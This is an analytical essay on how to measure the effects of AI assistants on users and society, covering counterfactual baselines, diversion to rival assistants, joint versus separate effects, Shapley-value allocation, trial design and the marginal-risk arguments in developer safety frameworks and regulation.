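When a developer withdraws a model but keeps the assistant, a before-and-after study compares two versions of one product. Users who hear about the withdrawal in advance can save their work or leave early, and some may keep using the old model through another company's product. If the withdrawal causes public protest, a mood survey the following week would measure anger about the decision as well as the effect of the new model. A developer could avoid most of these problems by withdrawing the model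 from randomly chosen accounts a few months before the rest.

In early 2026, many people left ChatGPT after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense. According to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate rose 200% in a month. After the department blacklisted Claude's developer, Anthropic, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States and Canada.

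People chose whether to switch assistants, so this was not a true natural experiment. Those who deleted ChatGPT over a defence contract probably differed from those who kept it in their politics, and perhaps in their mood and how closely they followed the news. Comparing the two groups' later well-being would mix these differences with the effects of the assistants. Anthropic had also run Super Bowl advertisements that raised Claude's daily users by 11%, so some of Claude's new users had come for other reasons.

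The episode is also a poor guide to diversion shares, because people who leave a company in protest are likely to choose a rival that seems to be on the other side of the dispute. If ChatGPT closed for financial reasons, many more of its users might go to Gemini, which had about 25% of daily US users at the time, compared with 4% for Claude.

Releases can isolate an assistant's effect better when they reach different places at different times. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which used Facebook's arrival at US colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that it worsened students' mental health. If a developer released an assistant in one country six months before a similar country, researchers could compare the two countries in the same way to measure the effect of adding that assistant to whatever people already had. For a new assistant in 2026, that would mostly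 be several other assistants.

### How many people a study needs

The usual formula for the size of a trial with two equal groups is

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d².

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person, and d is the size of the effect to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. With an SD of 15 points, the formula comes to about 3,500 ÷ d².

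| Effect to detect | Example | People per group if everyone's use changes | People per group if an offer changes use for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | A compared with no digital help | 35 | 880 |
| 4.1 points | A compared with each user's next-best alternative | 210 | 5,250 |
| 1 point | A compared with B | 3,500 | 88,000 |

The numbers in the last column are 25 times larger because an offer that changes the behavior of only a fifth of people produces an average difference a fifth as large, which takes 25 times as many participants to detect. Workarounds shrink the average difference in studies of bans in the same way. Encouragement designs therefore appeal mainly to companies with millions of users, which can randomize a default at almost no cost but rarely test how people write without help.

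Small trials can easily miss effects of the size that Allcott and colleagues found. Collis and Eggers found no significant effect on students' well-being or grades, but with about 60 students in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Detecting an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would take about 4,400 people per group.

Testing everyone at the start reduces the number of people a trial needs. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score removes about half of the variance in the last one, so the trial needs about half as many people.

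### A six-month study of one assistant

The following design would estimate how A affects the unaided writing of its regular users. The researchers recruit 1,500 adults in one country who have written with A at least once a week for the past three months. Participants must agree to accept any of the three arms. They first write a supervised essay without digital help, say what they would use for writing if A shut down for good, and let software record their use of all assistants for two weeks. A lottery then assigns 500 people to each arm.

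| Arm | What participants may use for six months | What the difference from the first arm estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Anything, as before | – |
| Lose A | Anything except A | A's next-best effect |
| Lose all assistants | Search without AI summaries, other software without AI, and other people | The effect of having A and its rivals available, compared with having neither |

The second and third arms differ only in whether people can use A's rivals, so comparing them shows how those rivals affect the writing of people who have lost A. The third arm does not estimate the joint effect of all assistants on society, because the participants' teachers, colleagues and friends can still use them.

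**Access and payment.** Software blocks A on both phones and computers, because blocking it only on phones would leave most serious writing unaffected. Like Aridor's participants, people learn about their restriction only hours before it begins, so they have little time to change their habits. Everyone receives the same weekly payment, including those who keep A, so that the payment doesn't give one group more reason to stay in the study. At the $25 a week that Allcott and colleagues paid, 26 weeks of payments would total $975,000. Some people may value keeping A for half a year more than the payment, and they would be missing from the results.

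**Tracking.** The software records time on every assistant, on search pages with AI summaries, and in writing programs that contain an assistant. It should cover computers as well as phones. Aridor could study only Android users, and Collis and Eggers had to rely on screenshots from students with iPhones. Each month, participants also export their conversation histories from every assistant they use, which shows some of their use on devices the software can't track. Work computers will still be a gap, so the researchers ask participants about them. The researchers also keep a dated record of the versions of A and its main rivals.

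Participants write further supervised essays after three and six months, and examiners mark them without knowing which arm each participant is in. A final essay three months after participants regain access would show whether any difference lasts. The researchers also record how much people write, because someone who loses A may write less instead of writing alone.

**Analysis.** The main result compares everyone assigned to the second arm with everyone assigned to the first, whatever tools they used, and adjusts for the first essay. If 20% of people in each arm never write the six-month essay, about 400 will remain, enough to detect a difference of 2.1 points. Suppose also that only 80% of the second arm stop using A. The researchers can then divide the difference by 0.8 to estimate the effect on those who stopped. They could detect an effect of 2.7 points in that group, so they could detect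 the minus 4.1 in the invented example.

The researchers then repeat the comparison among people with the same second choice, and check people's answers against what participants in the second arm actually did. With the invented shares, each arm would have about 60 people who would otherwise work alone, 100 who would search and 240 who would use B. The smallest effects the study could reliably detect in these groups are 6.8, 5.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. It would probably detect the 10-point loss compared with working alone and the 8-point loss compared with search, but it would miss the 1-point difference between A and B.

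## Separate effects and the joint effect of all assistants

Suppose one research team measures assistant A's next-best effect, another measures assistant B's, and both studies are unbiased. The sum of the two results can still be much smaller than the assistants' joint effect, because each team's comparison leaves the other assistant on the market.

### Two assistants, removed separately and together

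In the invented example, suppose 100 people use only A and another 100 use only B. Average scores on the unaided writing test are still 60 with A, 61 with B, 68 with a search engine and 70 with no digital help. If either assistant disappeared, 60% of its users would move to the other, 25% would use a search engine and 15% would work alone (the example's later diversion shares). If both disappeared, the 60% who would have switched assistants would also use a search engine.

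| What disappears | Points gained by A's users | Points gained by B's users | Effect of having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 1 + 25 × 8 + 15 × 10 = 410 | 0 | −410 |
| B | 0 | 60 × (−1) + 25 × 7 + 15 × 9 = 250 | −250 |
| Both | 85 × 8 + 15 × 10 = 830 | 85 × 7 + 15 × 9 = 730 | −1,560 |

The two separate effects add up to minus 660, less than half of the effect of both assistants together.

The missing 900 points come from people who would switch from one assistant to the other, which hides part of the harm each assistant does. Sixty of A's users would gain only 1 point each by moving to B but 8 by moving to a search engine, so the first team misses 7 points per user, or 420 in all. Sixty of B's users would lose 1 point each by moving to A but gain 7 by moving to a search engine, so the second team misses 8 points per user, or 480 in all.

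The correct sum removes the assistants one after the other:

effect of both = effect of A while B is available + effect of B once A has gone.

That is, −1,560 = −410 + (−1,150). B's effect changes from −250 to −1,150 when A disappears, because B gains 60 of A's users and its own users can no longer switch to A.

A regulator that judges each assistant separately could therefore reach the wrong decision. Suppose it requires each ban to recover at least 500 points. Banning A alone would recover 410 and banning B alone 250, so it would reject both bans. Banning both would recover 1,560 points, well over the 1,000 it requires for two bans.

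The gap is largest when the assistants are close substitutes. Both separate effects can then be zero, however much harm the two do together.

Separate effects can also add up to more than the joint effect when people use the assistants together. The report writer in the earlier example made 8 errors per 100 claims with neither assistant, 10 with A alone, 12 with B alone, and 4 when she checked one against the other. Removing A would add 8 errors and removing B would add 6, but removing both would add only 4. Each separate effect includes the whole benefit of checking, so adding them counts that benefit twice.

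A trial with four groups (both assistants, only A, only B and neither) would show how the effects combine.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers have studied similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains David Lewis's influential 1973 theory, which starts from the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. This idea can give the wrong answer when there is a backup. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, so the second, who would otherwise have fired, does not. The dictator would have died even if the first assassin had not taken aim, yet she clearly caused his death. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

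Lewis looked for a chain of events in which each event depends on the one before. By the time the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet depends on the first assassin's taking aim, so on Lewis's account her taking aim is a cause of the death.

Users of assistants can be in a similar position. Suppose a voter in the queue at a polling station asks A which candidate supports a policy. A gives the wrong name, and she votes for that person. If A had been unavailable, she would have asked B, which would have given the same wrong name, so A's next-best effect on her vote is zero. But once she enters the booth she can no longer ask B, so her vote depends on the answer she has just read, which came from A. By Lewis's account, asking A was a cause of her vote. A next-best effect of zero therefore doesn't show that an assistant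 played no part in the outcome.

Now suppose she asks both assistants, both give the wrong name, and either answer alone would have convinced her. Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination, since neither answer is a backup for the other. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory of causation because people have no clear judgements about them.

Courts have to decide cases in which each of several acts would have been enough to cause the harm. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses two people who carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Lawyers often apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This test would clear both people, which Ferey and Dehez say violates common sense.

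They trace the problem to the test's comparison, which removes one person's act and leaves everyone else's in place. The test therefore measures only what that act adds to all the others. A next-best effect has the same limitation because it is measured by removing A and leaving B on the market.

### Parfit on acts that harm together

Overdetermination also raises a moral question. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit held that an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it, so neither gunman harms the victim. But he thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

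Parfit limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. Without this limit, the set could also include the dancer Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the harm, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

Unlike death, the loss of a skill can be partial. In the invented example, withdrawing A alone would recover 410 of the 1,560 points, and withdrawing B alone would recover 250. The other 900 would be recovered only if both were withdrawn, so for those points A's and B's developers are in the same position as the gunmen.

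Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that the two gunmen act wrongly together but that, judged by all the facts, neither acts wrongly as an individual. He thought blame was a separate question and should depend on what each man intended and tried to do, not on luck. So each could be as guilty as a successful murderer if he meant to kill and did not know about the other.

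The draft also discusses people who know that their own restraint will probably change nothing, such as one polluter among many. Parfit argued that each person ought to hold back if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too. Holding back cannot make the outcome worse and might make it better.

Assistants differ from the gunmen because A's developer can change A instead of withdrawing it. The redesign described earlier, which asked users to write a first draft themselves, would raise the scores of those who stayed by 6 points whatever B's developer did. B makes withdrawing A less useful, but A's developer can still help the people who keep using A. Whether a small separate effect excuses the developer is a further question.

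### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

A court dividing responsibility for the 1,560 lost points between the two developers would need a rule. One such rule is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Parties are added one at a time, and each party's share is the change in the total when it is added, averaged over every possible order.

With two assistants, this requires the total effect when only A is available, when only B is available and when both are, each compared with having neither:

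| Available | Effect on A's usual users | Effect on B's usual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | −830 | 60 × (−8) = −480 | −1,310 |
| Only B | 60 × (−7) = −420 | −730 | −1,150 |
| Both | −830 | −730 | −1,560 |

If A arrives first, it adds minus 1,310. If it arrives second, it adds minus 410, the difference between minus 1,560 and minus 1,150. B adds minus 1,150 if it arrives first and minus 250 if it arrives second. The shares are therefore

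A: ½ × (−1,310 − 410) = −860

B: ½ × (−1,150 − 250) = −700.

Unlike the separate effects, the shares add up to minus 1,560. As Ferey and Dehez explain, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a party that never changes the outcome must get nothing, and parties with identical roles must get equal shares. If a case involves two separate harms, dividing each harm and adding the results must give the same shares as dividing both at once.

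Ferey and Dehez apply the Shapley value to three firms that pour chemicals into a pond where 75 units are enough to kill the fish. The first firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each. The fish would have survived if the first firm had poured in nothing, but they would still have died if only one of the others had done so. Under the but-for test, the first firm therefore pays for everything. Under the Shapley value, it pays two thirds and the others pay a sixth each. The others pay a share because the first firm's chemicals would not have reached 75 units without at least one of them. In a companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they argue that a weighted version of the Shapley value can take account of responsibility as well as causation.

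The Shapley value allocates a total between the assistants and is not a causal effect of either one. Withdrawing A would recover 410 points if B stayed and 1,310 if B had already been withdrawn. Neither figure equals A's Shapley value of 860, and a regulator that used that value to predict the result of banning A alone would expect more than twice the actual benefit.

Parfit gave another example of this mistake. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can lift them to safety. Four people besides you are ready to do this. If you join them, five people save a hundred lives, so your share is 20. If you go elsewhere, you can save ten people alone. Someone who compared shares would join the group, and ten people would die needlessly. The Shapley value also gives each of the five rescuers 20 lives, because their roles are identical. This may be a fair way to divide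 credit afterwards, but it is a bad guide to what to do.

The shares also depend on what counts as one assistant. Suppose B's developer sells the same product under two names, with 50 users each, and anyone who lost one version would move to the other. Nobody's test score changes, but A now comes before both versions of B in a third of the possible orders instead of half. So A's share shrinks from minus 860 to minus 710, and the total for B's developer grows from minus 700 to minus 850. A court would have to decide whether to count products, models or companies before it could use the rule.

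The calculation becomes harder as the number of assistants grows. With five assistants, there are 32 possible markets, including one with no assistants, but only one of the 32 exists. Researchers would have to estimate what people would do in the other 31.

### When rivals react

So far, B has been the same product whether or not A is on the market. In reality, B's developer might cut its price, copy one of A's features or relax B's restrictions because of A. If r₁ stands for rivals as they are with A on the market, r₀ for rivals as they would be without it, and W for everyone's total score, there are two effects to distinguish:

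effect with rivals fixed = W(with A, r₁) − W(without A, r₁)

effect with rivals reacting = W(with A, r₁) − W(without A, r₀).

The second effect includes everything A does by changing its rivals, even to people who have never used A.

Suppose that competition from A has led B's developer to make B write whole essays on request. Without A, B would ask users to do more of the work and its average score would be 64 instead of 61. Or competition may have improved B, which would score only 58 without A. If B's users stay with B in both cases and the diversion shares do not change, the results are:

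| B's score without A | Points A's users would gain without A | Points B's users would gain without A | A's effect with rivals reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 230 | −300 | +70 |
| 61 (no reaction) | 410 | 0 | −410 |
| 64 | 590 | 300 | −890 |

In the first row, A improves writing overall even though it harms its own users, because it led B's developer to improve B. In the last row, A does more than twice the harm that a study holding rivals fixed would find, and 300 of the 890 points of harm fall on people who use only B.

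A trial that assigns individual users cannot detect these reactions. If researchers take A away from 500 people, B's developer will not redesign B in response. People who keep A and people who lose it can use the same B, which competition with A has already shaped, so any effect A had on B cancels out when the researchers compare the groups.

Comparing countries helps only if rivals react differently in each. If B's developer sells one version worldwide, a ban on A in one country might leave B unchanged there. Italy's short ban on ChatGPT also gave rivals little time to build anything in response.

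A release can also bring new users to rivals. Advertising for A might persuade 20 people to try an assistant, and they might choose B. If they would otherwise have worked alone, they would lose 9 points each, or 180 in total, and a study of A's users would not count that loss.

### Documented reactions to a release

There is little evidence that one model's release changed rival products. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes two likely cases. Both involve Chinese models whose developers released, or promised to release, the trained parameters so that anyone could run the model.

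DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and charged software developers $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Taboga reports that US companies responded in part by releasing open models of their own. Use of open and Chinese models rose sharply over the next 18 months, but use of closed models kept growing. If R1's effect is defined to include rivals' reactions, it would therefore include the effects of some American models on people who never used R1.

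Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at a price much closer to those of leading US models. Taboga reports that US companies responded by quickly releasing products. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, so some people who wanted K3 may have used a rival's product instead.

This evidence is suggestive but does not establish that the Chinese releases caused the American ones. Large companies plan new models months in advance, so some of the US releases might have happened anyway. Taboga calls his share-price evidence descriptive. Shares in two rival Chinese developers fell around K3's release, Zhipu AI's by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%, but other news was also moving markets that week. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations of company earnings rather than effects on users.

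Usage data are also hard to interpret when rivals react. In his study of the OpenRouter marketplace, Fradkin had to assume that nothing else happened around a release that could have changed demand to a similar degree. A rival's price cut would violate that assumption. But if the release caused the price cut, the resulting change in demand is part of the release's effect when that effect is defined to include rivals' reactions. Researchers would need to know why the rival cut its price to decide whether to count that change.

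### People who never use an assistant

One assistant's new feature can change the web for everyone. PPC Land reports on a study of how searching changed after OpenAI gave more people access to web search in ChatGPT. By the twentieth week, the estimated fall in traditional searching was 17% of the earlier average of 33.5 queries a week. In a narrower comparison of logged-in users who had just gained access with anonymous users who had not, the estimated fall was 8.2% after twenty weeks. Visits that search engines sent to academic research sites fell by 32.8%, and visits to reference sites by 26.5%.

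Other evidence on search is less clear. The earlier, imprecise study of ChatGPT users without an account detected no such fall. London Business School's *How AI is changing the way we browse the web* (2026) tracked web activity and found that people searched less, visited fewer smaller websites and saw fewer advertisements after they adopted AI tools. People choose when to adopt a tool, so some of this change may have other causes.

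If websites lose enough visitors, they may publish less, leaving less to read even for people who have never used an assistant. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff as a result. It also reports that a travel blog, The Planet D, lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after Google launched AI Overviews. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. The Business Insider figure covers a period that began before ChatGPT existed, and websites can also lose visitors because of changes in search rankings or competition from video.

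Randomizing individual users would solve only part of this problem. An article in ProMarket reports a trial in which a browser extension randomly assigned people either to ordinary Google Search, with AI Overviews when they appeared, or to another condition. Such a trial can show how the summaries affect where people click. But if a news site has already dismissed a fifth of its journalists, the articles they would have written will be missing for every group, and the comparison will not measure that loss.

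Assistants can affect non-users through other people too. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still have a friend who is too busy with one to talk, as in Tappin's example. If 1,000 non-users in the invented example each lost half a point because colleagues had stopped commenting on their drafts, they would lose 500 points in total, more than the 410 points that A's own users lose because of A with rivals fixed. A study that recruited only users would not detect this loss.

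## Whether a developer may measure harm from what its rivals already do

If most of A's users would otherwise have turned to an equally harmful rival, A's developer can claim that its model changed very little. The full argument has four steps:

1. A model's harm is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.
2. Without this model, people would have used a similar one from a rival.
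3. The model therefore adds little harm.
4. Restricting this model alone would therefore achieve little, so its developer may release it.

People mostly make this argument about misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks, where some danger already exists. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. The same argument could apply to lost skills or loneliness.

### The case for comparing a model with what already exists

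*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for measuring the marginal risk of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A test showing that the model answers such questions is therefore weak evidence that it makes an attack more likely.

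They proposed that anyone claiming that open models increase a risk should do six things:

- describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
- estimate the risk that exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- give evidence of the extra risk
- consider how easily new defences could deal with it
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. They concluded only that those studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong.

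Comparing a model with existing tools can still show that it adds risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers and defenders had used automated tools for this for years. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Photo-editing software could already produce these, but open models let people without any expertise make convincing images of a particular person.

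The same reasoning can apply to ordinary use. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) recommends comparing the effects of using models for search with those of existing web search.

Ignoring rivals can also lead a regulator to block an assistant that reduces harm. Suppose a country has 1,200 successful online frauds a year, and a cautious developer releases an assistant that refuses most requests from fraudsters. Some people switch to it from a less careful rival, and the number of frauds falls to 1,150. If there would be only 1,000 frauds without AI, a regulator who used that as the baseline would find 150 extra frauds and might block the assistant, which would bring the total back to 1,200.

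This is a strong case for asking what a model adds, but it does not show that rivals are the right baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes an earlier policy brief that suggested comparing open models with either closed models or older technologies. These two comparisons can give different answers. Kapoor and colleagues also allow several baselines, including hypothetical ones.

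They also did not claim that a model with low marginal risk is acceptable to release. They wrote that their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A developer that shows its model adds little harm still needs a separate argument for releasing it.

### Whether people would have used a similar rival

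The claim that users would have gone to a similar rival is a prediction about diversion shares, and it is often only partly true. In the invented writing-skill example, A's users scored 1 point lower than they would have with B, but A's next-best effect was minus 4.1 points because many of them would have gone somewhere other than B. A developer that reported only the 1-point difference would understate its assistant's effect by about three quarters, even if it were justified in taking rivals into account.

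The rival also has to be similar in the respect that causes the harm. Two assistants may write equally good essays while only one helps with fraud. Developers of closed models can add safeguards and watch for misuse, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work, because people can often get around them. A developer that claims a rival's model is just as dangerous should likewise have to show that the rival's safeguards fail as often as its own.

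### Which systems belong in the baseline

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, generally favour limits on the increase in risk where AI adds to an existing danger. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to count the company's own systems or only its competitors'.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose another invented country would have 1,270 frauds a year after a company replaces its old model with a new one.

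| Baseline | Frauds a year | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistants | 1,000 | 270 (27%) |
| Rivals' current assistants, but none from this company | 1,200 | 70 (6%) |
| Rivals' current assistants and this company's old model | 1,260 | 10 (1%) |

The increase of 10 is the effect of the update and the right figure for choosing between the two models. But the company could also withdraw both, so when it includes its old model in the baseline, it treats 60 frauds that it could prevent as background. A company that updated its model often enough could describe every release as nearly harmless.

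Percentages can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and they recommend stating increases in absolute terms. The table has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each percentage has a different denominator.

### When rivals have not released anything yet

A developer might also include models it expects its rivals to release soon. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

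Suppose the developers of A and B each have an unreleased model that would lead to 50 extra frauds. Fraudsters need only one such model, so releasing both would also lead to 50. If A's developer is certain that B's developer will release its model, it can calculate that its own release would add no frauds. B's developer can make the same calculation about A's developer. Both then release their models, and neither counts any of the 50 frauds as its own.

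The calculation changes if the rival's release is uncertain. If there is an 80% chance that B's developer will release B whatever A's developer does, A's release adds an expected 10 frauds, because in one case out of five there would otherwise have been none. But B's developer may be waiting to see what A's developer does, and a developer that treats its rivals' plans as fixed leaves out this part of its own effect. If holding A back would lower the chance of B's release from 80% to 50%, the expected number of frauds without A would be 25, and A's release would add 25 rather than 10.

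### How small increases add up

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) accepts that comparing a new model with available models can be useful. But it warns against relying on that comparison alone, because more models appear each year and using existing ones as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially.

Suppose that ten companies each release one model, and each release raises the risk by 2% compared with the level just before it. If the risk starts at 100, it ends at

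100 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 122.

The total increase is about 22%, although no release added more than 2% to the baseline its developer used. After 35 such releases, the risk would have doubled. A rule that allowed each release to raise the risk by up to 5% over the latest baseline would permit all of them. If the limit were instead 5% over the original level of 100, the third release would exceed it by bringing the risk to about 106.

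Real risks need not grow this steadily. Defences may improve, and a new model that only replaces an older one may add no risk. Developers can also withdraw closed models, which lowers the baseline again, but they can't do this with open models that people have already downloaded. Raman and colleagues particularly object to judging each open release by how much risk it adds over the last one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

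In a footnote, they take a stricter position and reject a baseline that includes every other available model, because some widely available models lack adequate safeguards and can already cause significant harm. Including those models would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

Each increase would also be very hard to measure. Raman and colleagues recommend at least identifying "substantial" increases, which they define as larger than merely detectable ones. In the biology trial described earlier, 6.6% of people with only the internet completed the core tasks. Suppose the same share of people succeed at a dangerous task, and a new model raises this to 6.73%, a relative increase of 2%. A trial would need about 550,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten developers could each run a careful trial, detect no increase, and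 together raise the risk by 22%.

### Why a fixed baseline can be unfair

Measuring every release from the original level captures the total increase in risk, but it can attribute harm to a developer that didn't cause it and can't prevent it. Before the tenth release in the example, the risk was already about 119.5. The tenth developer could prevent only a further increase of 2.4 by holding back. A regulator who held that developer responsible for the total increase of 22 would overstate its contribution about ninefold.

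A fixed baseline also favours the companies that release first. Under the 5% rule measured from 100, the first two companies could release their models and the third could not, even if all three models were equally dangerous. The third could reasonably object to having to make up for the others.

One solution would be to set a limit for the total and divide it among the developers. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar approach for US rocket launches, where the limit was divided by type of accident. The industry had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If society accepted a total increase of 20% from AI, ten developers could each have 2 percentage points. But regulators would have to decide what to do about an eleventh, and whether a company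 with a hundred times as many users should get a larger share.

Other industries also use comparisons with competitors, but differently. Koessler and colleagues report that US nuclear regulators looked at coal, the competing source of electricity, when deciding how much risk to accept from nuclear power. This differs from letting the operator of each new reactor compare it with the most dangerous reactor already running.

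### Why "restricting it alone achieves little" does not settle the matter

Restricting several assistants might achieve a lot even when restricting only one would achieve little. The earlier calculation with A and B showed that the combined effect can be large when each separate effect is small. The argument can therefore be a good objection to banning one product and also a reason for rules that cover all of them.

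It also covers only two options, releasing the model as it is or not releasing it, although a developer can usually change the model. Suppose stronger safeguards would reduce the number of frauds after the release from 1,270 to 1,230. Those 40 frauds depend on the developer's choice of safeguards, so the fact that rivals would still be available if it withdrew does not excuse them. Stronger safeguards might send some fraudsters to rivals, but the 1,230 should already include the frauds they would commit there.

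Safeguards cost money and can annoy legitimate users, who could leave for a less careful rival. A developer weighing this trade-off should count the harm those users would go on to do or suffer elsewhere. To do that, it needs to estimate how many would leave and where they would go, and it can't infer either from the mere fact that rivals exist.

### The baselines researchers use

Researchers use "marginal risk" for quite different quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the risk without language models and then estimate how much the models add. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, calculating the yearly damage roughly as

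number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $20,000 of damage per success, for a total of $1 million a year. If AI increased these figures to 120 attackers, 12 attempts and a 6% success rate, the total would be about $1.73 million, so the marginal risk would be about $730,000. The total rises by 73% because the three 20% increases multiply.

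The researchers calculate the marginal risk for a world in which every attacker makes full use of AI, so the result is close to a joint effect, not the effect of one company's model. In their modeling, AI available in 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

A baseline without AI becomes harder to estimate as time passes, because future researchers will have to work out how much cybercrime there would have been without AI from increasingly old data. The researchers relied mostly on statistics from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, whereas Claude 4.5 Sonnet later solved about 60%. This improvement also means that the low marginal risk Kapoor and colleagues found for software flaws in early 2024 may no longer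 hold.

The baseline for some dangers is zero. The method's developers note that an AI system escaping human control has no equivalent in a world without AI, so all of that danger counts as marginal risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows developers to argue that a system is at least as safe as a comparator, such as the previous version, when nobody can establish how safe it is in absolute terms. The baseline can therefore change with each release.

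Lee and colleagues use the example of a system for assessing bids for government contracts. Two people used to review each bid, and the new process replaces one of them with GPT-4o. In a test with 200 artificial bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse. The comparison is sensible for an agency choosing between the two processes, though two human reviewers who agree can both be wrong.

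In another example, a developer infers that a new language model is safe and acceptable because it does at least as well on safety tests as widely used ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini. If those models are unsafe, a new model that is unsafe in the same way will pass. Lee and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of comparator, for example by its record in use, but a model can be popular for reasons unrelated to safety.

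Allowing a small margin makes the problem worse. Suppose a new version counts as "no worse" if its error rate is at most 1 percentage point above the previous version's. Ten updates could then raise the rate from 3% to 13% without any version failing the test. Statisticians who design drug trials call this biocreep, and one remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the original standard or the best one available.

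### What companies allow themselves to do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company manages the most serious risks from its models. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI would

- rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed
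- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

The conditions are stricter than the rival-baseline argument alone. Public acknowledgement would let outsiders check the company's reasoning, and under the first condition the company could not act merely because it expects a rival to be careless.

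The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI would assess the risk after the rival had already raised it. Ten companies with the same clause could each correctly find that their own adjustment made no meaningful difference. The last condition limits how far OpenAI could relax its safeguards, but only relative to the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective than the rival.

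OpenAI later published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit laws such as the EU's AI Act. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI plans to keep developing the Preparedness Framework, so the wording about competitors could change.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, gave the reason for such a clause more openly. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. This commitment combined two baselines, using the rival's model to decide on Anthropic's safeguards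 and the total risk to argue for regulation.

### The test in the EU's AI Act

The ban on manipulative techniques described earlier is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. Tappin found no stated baseline for the ban, and notes that it can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. Tappin also notes that there had not yet been any major enforcement cases as of mid-2026.

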